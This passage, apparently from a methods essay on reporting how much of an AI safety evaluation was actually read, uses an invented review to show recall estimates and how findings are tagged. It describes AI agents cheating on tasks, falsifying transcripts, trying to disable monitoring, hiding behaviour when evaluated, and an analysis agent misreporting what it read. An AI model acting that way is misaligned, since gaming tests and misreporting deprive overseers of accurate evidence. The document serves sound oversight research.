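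Holst and colleagues have proposed PRISMA-trAIce, a checklist for reporting AI that reviewers use as a tool. Moher, who was one of the two senior authors of PRISMA 2020, responded with other researchers in a letter titled *PRISMA-trAIce: A Name Without Endorsement*. A team that follows the checklist may still disclose useful information, but it should not describe the checklist as part of the official PRISMA guidance.

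### Document review in lawsuits

In a US civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and a large company may have millions of emails to search. In technology-assisted review, lawyers label some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and software uses the labels to rank or classify the rest. With newer systems, lawyers can give a language model written instructions instead of labeled examples.

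US federal rules don't set a minimum recall or a number of documents people must read. The two sides often negotiate how to search and how to test the results. A judge can settle a dispute between them or turn their agreement into an order, which binds them in that case. A protocol from one case can be a useful model for another, but it isn't a general rule.

The federal rules require someone, usually a lawyer, to sign the response to a request for documents and certify that it follows a reasonable inquiry. If the certification breaks the rules without substantial justification, the judge must impose a sanction. The signature makes the signer answerable for the whole process, including the parts that software carried out, even if the signer hasn't read every document.

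Lawyers often disagree about how much of that process to disclose. The side that requested the documents may want to see the training examples, because wrong labels can lead the software to reject relevant documents. The other side may object that some of the examples are irrelevant documents, which it doesn't have to hand over, and that its choice of examples could reveal its legal strategy. An elusion sample avoids this problem because it doesn't reveal how the lawyers trained the software, although the two sides may still disagree about who should judge the sample.

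A lawsuit also has an opponent who wants to find gaps and may already know about some of the documents. For example, if a supplier has an email from the company that is missing from the company's production, the supplier's lawyers know the search or screening failed. The agents' message board was a similar second record in the Hugging Face case.

### Financial audits

Auditors check whether a company's accounts give a fair picture of its finances. They often select a sample of transactions and compare each one with an invoice, a contract or a bank record. With software, they can instead compare every transaction with the company's delivery and payment records.

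Testing every item removes the uncertainty that comes from sampling, but not the need for further checks. Suppose a program compares a million sales with delivery records and finds 2,000 that don't match. Someone still has to find out whether these are late deliveries, typing errors or invented sales. The other 998,000 may not all be genuine either, because a company that invents a sale can also invent a delivery record. A claim to have "tested 100% of transactions" therefore means only that the program compared every sale with the delivery records.

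The program also can't find a transaction that is missing from all the records it received. Auditors need separate evidence that the records are complete, such as statements obtained directly from a bank.

Under binding auditing standards for companies listed in the US, auditors must document who did each piece of work and when, and who reviewed it. They must also identify the documents they inspected, so that another auditor can repeat the check. By this standard, the Hugging Face report's statement that the investigators read "many" messages would be too vague.

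Regulators inspect audit files and can fine a firm or bar an auditor from practising. They have punished auditors who signed for work that nobody had done. A person's signature is also a self-report, so an inspector has to compare it with other evidence, such as when somebody opened a file or the notes they made on it.

### What carries over to safety evaluations

With little change, safety evaluators could adopt PRISMA's separate counts and the audit rule on identifying inspected items. Both are useful whether the reader is a person or a model, and neither depends on the kind of document. Evaluators would first need to define their units, as PRISMA does, because one test run can produce several transcripts if the agent uses sub-agents, and the same transcript can appear twice in the data.

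The other professions' idea of a complete search is harder to borrow. Systematic reviewers usually decide in advance which databases to search and which studies are eligible, and lawyers work from a written request. Safety evaluators may not know what to look for until they have read some transcripts. The falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face case, for example, were discovered only during the investigation.

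Reviewers of research sometimes have a milder version of this problem. After Eicher and da Silva finished their original 38 questions, they realised they needed more information and added 32 more. They recorded the date of the change and asked the models the new questions about every study. Safety evaluators can do the same when they discover a new kind of misconduct, but they need to screen the earlier transcripts again before saying how common it is.

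The effect of a missed item also differs. Eicher and da Silva found that leaving out the five papers a person had added changed none of their main percentages by more than 0.8 points. A few random omissions often make little difference to a review that estimates an average or a common feature. But if only one agent in 10,000 runs tried to disable its monitoring, missing that transcript would change the answer to whether any agent tried from yes to no. A recall that is good enough for a research review or a lawsuit may therefore be too low for a safety evaluation.

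Outsiders can often obtain the papers in a research review and repeat part of the work. They usually can't obtain an AI company's transcripts, and no opposing party has a right to demand them. An agent may also react to being evaluated by hiding its behaviour or altering the record, which isn't normally a risk with research papers. An evaluator who follows the reporting rules of these professions would still need evidence that the transcripts are genuine, and an independent person with enough access to check that evidence.

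## What should a coverage statement contain?

In a coverage statement, reviewers report how many items were examined in each way and by whom. Suppose reviewers conclude that "agents cheated in about 3% of runs". To judge this, a reader has to know which runs the reviewers never saw, how many cases of cheating they probably missed, and how the work was divided between the model and people.

### What a reader needs to know

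The conclusion is about 10,000 runs, but the reviewers had only 9,600 transcripts. They should give both numbers and explain the difference as far as they can. If people find three cases in the random sample of 300, the reviewers estimate that agents cheated in about 200 to 450 of the 9,600. Agents may have cheated in none or all of the 400 runs without transcripts, so the range for all 10,000 is about 200 to 850. The missing transcripts add more uncertainty than the sampling does.

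The reviewers should also explain how they obtained the items. If they used a search, readers need the query, because it limits what the conclusion can cover. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, most of the transcripts came from a search for the agents' message board.

Reviewers should next give the counts for each kind of examination, with separate figures for people and models. If a model screened the items, they should also report how many it received whole, how many it received in pieces and how many it gave no answer for. They need separate counts for each question when coverage differs, as it did in the Hugging Face case, where a model checked 1,300 transcripts for some behaviours and 10 to 30 for another.

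To interpret a model's labels, a reader needs to know which model produced them, which company ran it, what instructions it had and which parts of the items the software left out. The company matters because providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The network also asks evaluators to record each change to the model's instructions, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

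For every sample, the reviewers should state which items it came from, how they drew it and whether the readers knew the model's labels. They can then report precision and estimated recall. They need to give an interval for recall, which depends on the 300 sampled transcripts, but not for precision here, because people read all 240 flagged transcripts. Other readers might still have confirmed a different number of those.

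If a count depends on an analysis agent's own account of what it read, the reviewers should state how they checked that account and how often it was wrong. They should also list any analysis that nobody read. Otherwise, a reader who learns that agents analysed twelve kinds of behaviour will assume that somebody read all twelve results.

### The completed statement

The table completes the statement for the invented review, assuming three cases in the random sample. It adds invented details, such as the reasons for the missing transcripts.

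| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Did the agent get a passing score by a method the task forbade? |
| Population | 10,000 runs |
| Not obtained | 400 runs. In 330, the software crashed before saving a transcript. The reviewers don't know why the other 70 are missing |
| Selection | The developer supplied every transcript it had saved, and the reviewers compared the run numbers with the launch log |
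| Screened by a model | 9,600 transcripts: 9,150 whole and 450 in pieces. The reviewers repeated 35 that first returned no answer |
| Model and instructions | The appendix gives the model's name, version and provider, and the full prompt. The model received each task's rules, and the prompt did not change |
| Flagged | 240 transcripts |
| Read in full by a person | 540 transcripts: the 240 flagged and 300 of the 9,360 unflagged |
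| Sampling | A program drew the 300 at random, using a seed that an outsider chose after the labels were final. Readers knew which transcripts the model had flagged |
| Second reader | Judged the three cases from the random sample and 40 random flagged transcripts without seeing the first verdicts, and disagreed on 4 of the 40 |
| Confirmed cases | 183: 180 flagged and 3 from the random sample |
| Precision | 75% |
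| Elusion | 1.0% (95% interval 0.2% to 2.9%) |
| Recall | 66% (95% interval 40% to 90%) |
| Estimated cases in the 9,600 | About 270 (95% interval 200 to 450) |
| Agents' own accounts | An analysis agent reported reading all 183 confirmed cases in full. The trace shows that it received 171 whole and parts of 12 |
| Unread output | The agent wrote 60 pages on how the agents cheated, and people read 22 of them |

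Some entries in the coverage statement make the review look worse. Readers who know the model has flagged a transcript may judge it differently, and the second reader's four disagreements suggest that the figure of 180 is uncertain. People who use the review can allow for both problems only because the reviewers disclosed them.

The reviewers can write most of the left-hand column, and some of the right, before screening begins. The International Network considers it best practice to agree on the method and prepare a draft report before testing. Choosing the flagging threshold and sample size in advance also prevents the reviewers from adjusting them to get a better recall figure.

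Many people will read only the summary, so it should include a short version of the coverage statement: "A model screened transcripts of 9,600 of the 10,000 runs. People read 540 in full, confirmed cheating in 183, and estimate about 270 cases in the 9,600 (200 to 450)." The full table should be in the same document. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard that gives developers no credit for information published elsewhere, because important details can otherwise get lost. For example, the shorter of UK AISI's two accounts of its hacking exercises leaves out a serious fault that the longer one explains.

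### Tagging each finding

The statement covers the review as a whole, but the review's findings may have very different support. Möller (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites*, used models to look for medical, legal and editorial problems on 56,198 pages from 84 websites. A useful table near the end of the paper shows these differences by listing each task he gave to models and what the results can support.

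The models' first sorting of pages shows only where each page stands in the process. Their closer reviews produced "candidate evidence". A comparison between two models shows how consistent they were, but not whether they were right. Möller would publish a claim about a particular page or insurer only after a person had checked the quotation, its context, the official source where one applies, and any counterarguments.

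Möller's table describes tasks, so its labels are easily lost when someone quotes a single number from the paper. Reviewers can avoid this by tagging each finding. The examples below are also invented.

| Tag | Finding |
|---|---|
| Counted by software | 400 runs have no transcript |
| Model label only | Agents complained about their instructions in 1,120 transcripts |
| Quotation matched by a program | In 37 transcripts, the agent mentioned the answer key by name |
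| Passage read by a person | In 12 of those 37, the agent discussed whether opening the key was allowed |
| Item read in full by a person | Agents cheated in 180 of the 240 flagged transcripts |
| Confirmed by a second reader | Agents cheated in three of the 300 randomly chosen transcripts |
| Estimated from a random sample | Agents cheated in about 270 of the 9,600 transcripts |

A finding that depends on several steps should carry the tag of the weakest one. For example, if people confirmed all the cases of cheating but only a model classified how each agent cheated, the finding "most agents cheated by copying the answer key" should be tagged "model label only".

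In the Hugging Face report, this three-word tag would apply to the figure of 700 attackers. Including the tag in the opening summary would have spared readers a search through the appendix.

Reviewers must record the support for a finding while they work, because they may not be able to reconstruct it later. Möller had a model search the 84 websites for five kinds of public information, such as editorial standards, which produced 420 entries. A later check confirmed 419 and changed one. The file does not show who made the check or when, and Möller writes that it is impossible to reconstruct how much people were involved. He therefore labels the results exploratory and not independently verified by a person.

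Tags also need exact verbs. Möller's models recorded 35,998 possible problems, and all of them "underwent" a check for a supporting quotation, but the program found the quoted words on the page for only 31,347 (87%). Möller explains the difference, but the tag "quotation checked" would hide it because it applies to all 35,998, while "quotation matched" applies only to the 31,347.

### Wording a negative finding

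"We found no evidence that agents disabled their monitoring" is true if the reviewers searched thoroughly and also if they hardly searched at all. An exact version describes the search. Suppose the reviewers asked the model about this too, and told the people who read the 540 transcripts to look for it. They could write:

"A model screened 9,600 of the 10,000 runs for attempts to disable monitoring and flagged none. When tested on 20 planted examples, it flagged 17. People read 540 transcripts in full, including 300 drawn at random from the 9,360 that the model had not flagged for cheating, and found no attempts. Up to about 94 of the 9,600 transcripts could still contain an attempt (95% limit). These results do not cover the 400 missing runs."

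A reader can now see that the reviewers have ruled out frequent attempts but not rare ones. The difference is important because even one case of a behaviour this serious would matter.

An empty result is more reassuring when the screen's recall is higher. If the screen catches half of such cases and its misses are independent, it has only a 3% chance of missing all of five cases. With a recall of 10%, it has a 5% chance of missing all of 28. The reviewers can't calculate recall from real cases when they have found none, so they should report the 17 out of 20 as a result on planted examples, not as the screen's recall.

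The wording should also be limited to what the reviewers could observe. The International Network points out that a model may know it is being tested without mentioning it. "No agent wrote that it suspected a test" is therefore a better conclusion than "no agent suspected a test".

Möller follows this rule when reporting what he did not find. On 80 of the 84 websites, the search found no disclosure that the insurer used AI to produce content. He records this as "not found in path" and lists where the search looked, including the home page, the legal notice, the contact pages and the health information sections. He doesn't conclude that these insurers have no rules on AI.

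He is equally careful with the 37,983 pages that his models classified as lower priority. When another model looked at 300 of them, it found possible problems on 100. A reader who took "lower priority" to mean "no problem found" would have been badly misled. The rate also depended on the model. Two others examined the same 100 pages, and one marked 31 as serious candidates for review while the other marked 7.

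The same approach would improve the Hugging Face report's conclusion that agents very rarely thought of alerting a human. An exact version would be: "A model screened about 1,300 transcripts and returned ten possible cases, of which we accept three to six. We have not measured how many it missed."

### How existing rules compare

Several organisations have published rules or guidance on reporting AI evaluations. Most of it concerns tests of what a model can do, where another model often grades the answers. A grading model can make the same kinds of error as a screening model, so much of the guidance also applies to screening.

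STREAM is a voluntary standard with 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological tests. McCaslin and colleagues developed it with advice from 23 experts, and they award a full point, half a point or nothing for each criterion. The table compares it with the International Network's guidance.

| Field | McCaslin and colleagues | International Network |
|---|---|---|
| Population and missing items | Number of test items used, number in the full test, and how evaluators chose any subset, but no count of lost runs | What the test covers and excludes, but no count of lost runs |
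| Work by people and models | Who or what graded the answers, but no count of what people read | People should read transcripts, but no count required |
| Model and instructions | Grading model, any modifications and an example prompt | Version, provider, settings and prompt templates |
| Sampling for the human check | Whether people checked all the answers or a subset | A representative sample |
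| Error rates | Level of agreement with people or another model | A comparison with human labels, and uncertainty in the results |
| Agents' own accounts | Not included | Not included |
| Unread output | Not included | Not included |

Agreement is a poor substitute for recall when cases are rare. In the invented review, the screen made 60 false alarms and missed about 94 cases, so it agreed with the human verdicts on 98.4% of the 9,600 transcripts. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.69, and STREAM accepts it as one of its statistics. Neither figure shows that the screen missed about a third of the cases. Evaluators who use STREAM for this kind of work should also report recall.

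STREAM comes closest to covering unread output in its criterion on how much time the evaluators had to interpret the results before the model's release. Readers could take a very short period as a warning that nobody had time to study everything. However, the Hugging Face investigators disclosed their six-day period, and readers still needed the separate list of analyses the investigators hadn't read.

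In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), of which CAISI is part, published *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a preliminary draft of voluntary practices. One of its three parts is about analysing and reporting results. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft covers statistical uncertainty, suggests considering results for individual items as well as totals, and recommends that evaluators qualify their claims. These recommendations would support the fields on error rates and the tags for findings. The reporting practices discussed in the comment don't include checking agents' accounts of their reading or listing unread output.

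The draft also describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers want NIST to treat it as a precondition for a meaningful safety evaluation of agents. In their own work, a model read transcripts of customer service agents and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, a pattern the final scores didn't show. Their comment doesn't give that model's recall, so a reader can't tell how many violations of each kind it missed.

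Published transcripts let outsiders look for problems that the evaluators didn't anticipate. NIST gives the example of SWE-bench, a test of programming ability. After someone discovered that agents could find solutions in a project's version history, others used the published transcripts to assess how much this had affected the scores. NIST suggests that evaluators who want to keep part of a test secret could release data on a representative subset of tasks. Such samples are a useful supplement to a coverage statement but can't replace it, because a reader with 20 transcripts still doesn't know how many of the others anyone read.

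The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, sets broader requirements. As the International Network notes, an appendix to its safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the evidence supports the conclusion about the test, and external validity means that the result applies outside the test. A coverage statement would help a developer demonstrate internal validity, since a count of cheating agents isn't valid if the screen missed most of them. It would also help others reproduce the review. But the three requirements don't specify which counts to publish.

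### Objections

Evaluators may object to the time required, most of which goes to the human reading behind the estimate of recall, since software already has most of the counts. Reading 300 transcripts at an hour each would take one person seven and a half weeks. In the Hugging Face case, where a million-token transcript takes about 50 hours to read, 300 would take more than seven years. Evaluators in that position could read randomly chosen passages instead, but they would miss misconduct that only becomes apparent across a whole transcript.

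Evaluators who lack the resources to take a sample can write "recall not estimated", which takes seconds and keeps readers from assuming that the screen found everything. McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to require little work beyond a rigorous evaluation, and found that a few sentences were enough to meet many of its criteria. The International Network leaves open what evaluators with few resources should do first. For a safety review, the counts for people and models and the list of unread output are good places to start, because they take very little work and can change how a reader understands every finding.

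Companies may also want to keep some of the information confidential. OpenAI, for example, redacted numbers as well as text from the Hugging Face report. Reviewers can sometimes publish percentages instead of totals. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving other sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishing a statement from that body. Readers then have to trust the independent body, but they no longer depend only on the company.

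Möller doesn't release his prompts, thresholds and code, which he treats as proprietary, but he does publish how many pages received each kind of review and which results outsiders can't reproduce. An evaluator can therefore be open about coverage while keeping the method secret, though outsiders can't test whether Möller's prompts were any good.

Numbers such as "recall 66%" can look more exact than they are. The interval helps, but it covers only sampling error, so the reviewers should mention the missing runs and possible mistakes by the human readers next to it. Leaving the estimate out would be worse, because many readers would then assume that recall was close to 100%.

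A coverage statement should also say what each estimate applies to. Möller's check of lower-priority pages found possible problems in 33.3% of those he checked, with an interval of 28.2% to 38.8%. He deliberately chose pages that were more likely to have problems, and he warns readers not to apply the interval to the other pages. Without that warning, someone could multiply 33.3% by all 37,983 lower-priority pages and report about 12,700 possible problems, and the interval could make this mistake look more scientific.

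The most serious objection is that people may complete the form without doing the reading. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) studied 71 people who tested an AI shopping assistant for failures, both with and without help from AI. With help, the average success rate of their attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. One AI agent suggested attacks, another marked possible failures in the responses and a third drafted the audit report. The participants were supposed to make the final judgement and decide what to submit, but they often accepted the agents' assessments and drafts with little change.

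A person may read a draft report carefully and leave it unedited because it needs no changes, but a reader who sees only the submitted report can't distinguish that from a quick click of approval. Park and colleagues also interviewed four responsible AI specialists, who wanted to know what an audit had covered, how it had produced its findings and whether they could reproduce successful attacks after a fix. A coverage statement could supply the first two, but not if an AI agent drafts it and a person approves it without edits, because it would then be another self-report.

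Software should fill in the counts from its own records, and the people who did the reading should supply the human verdicts. Specific questions make it harder to give empty answers. In STREAM, their reporting standard, McCaslin and colleagues replaced vague questions, such as how developers made a test, with specific ones, such as whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key. Even so, evaluators can get full credit for STREAM's criterion on checking a grading model by explaining why they didn't check it. This is fair in a reporting standard, but it means a high score doesn't show that anyone did the checks.

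An outsider can test some of the entries. They could pick ten transcripts at random from the 540 listed as read in full by people, and ask for each reader's notes and the times the reader opened and closed the file. If someone closed a novel-length transcript after two minutes, the reviewers would have to change its entry from "read in full" to "opened".
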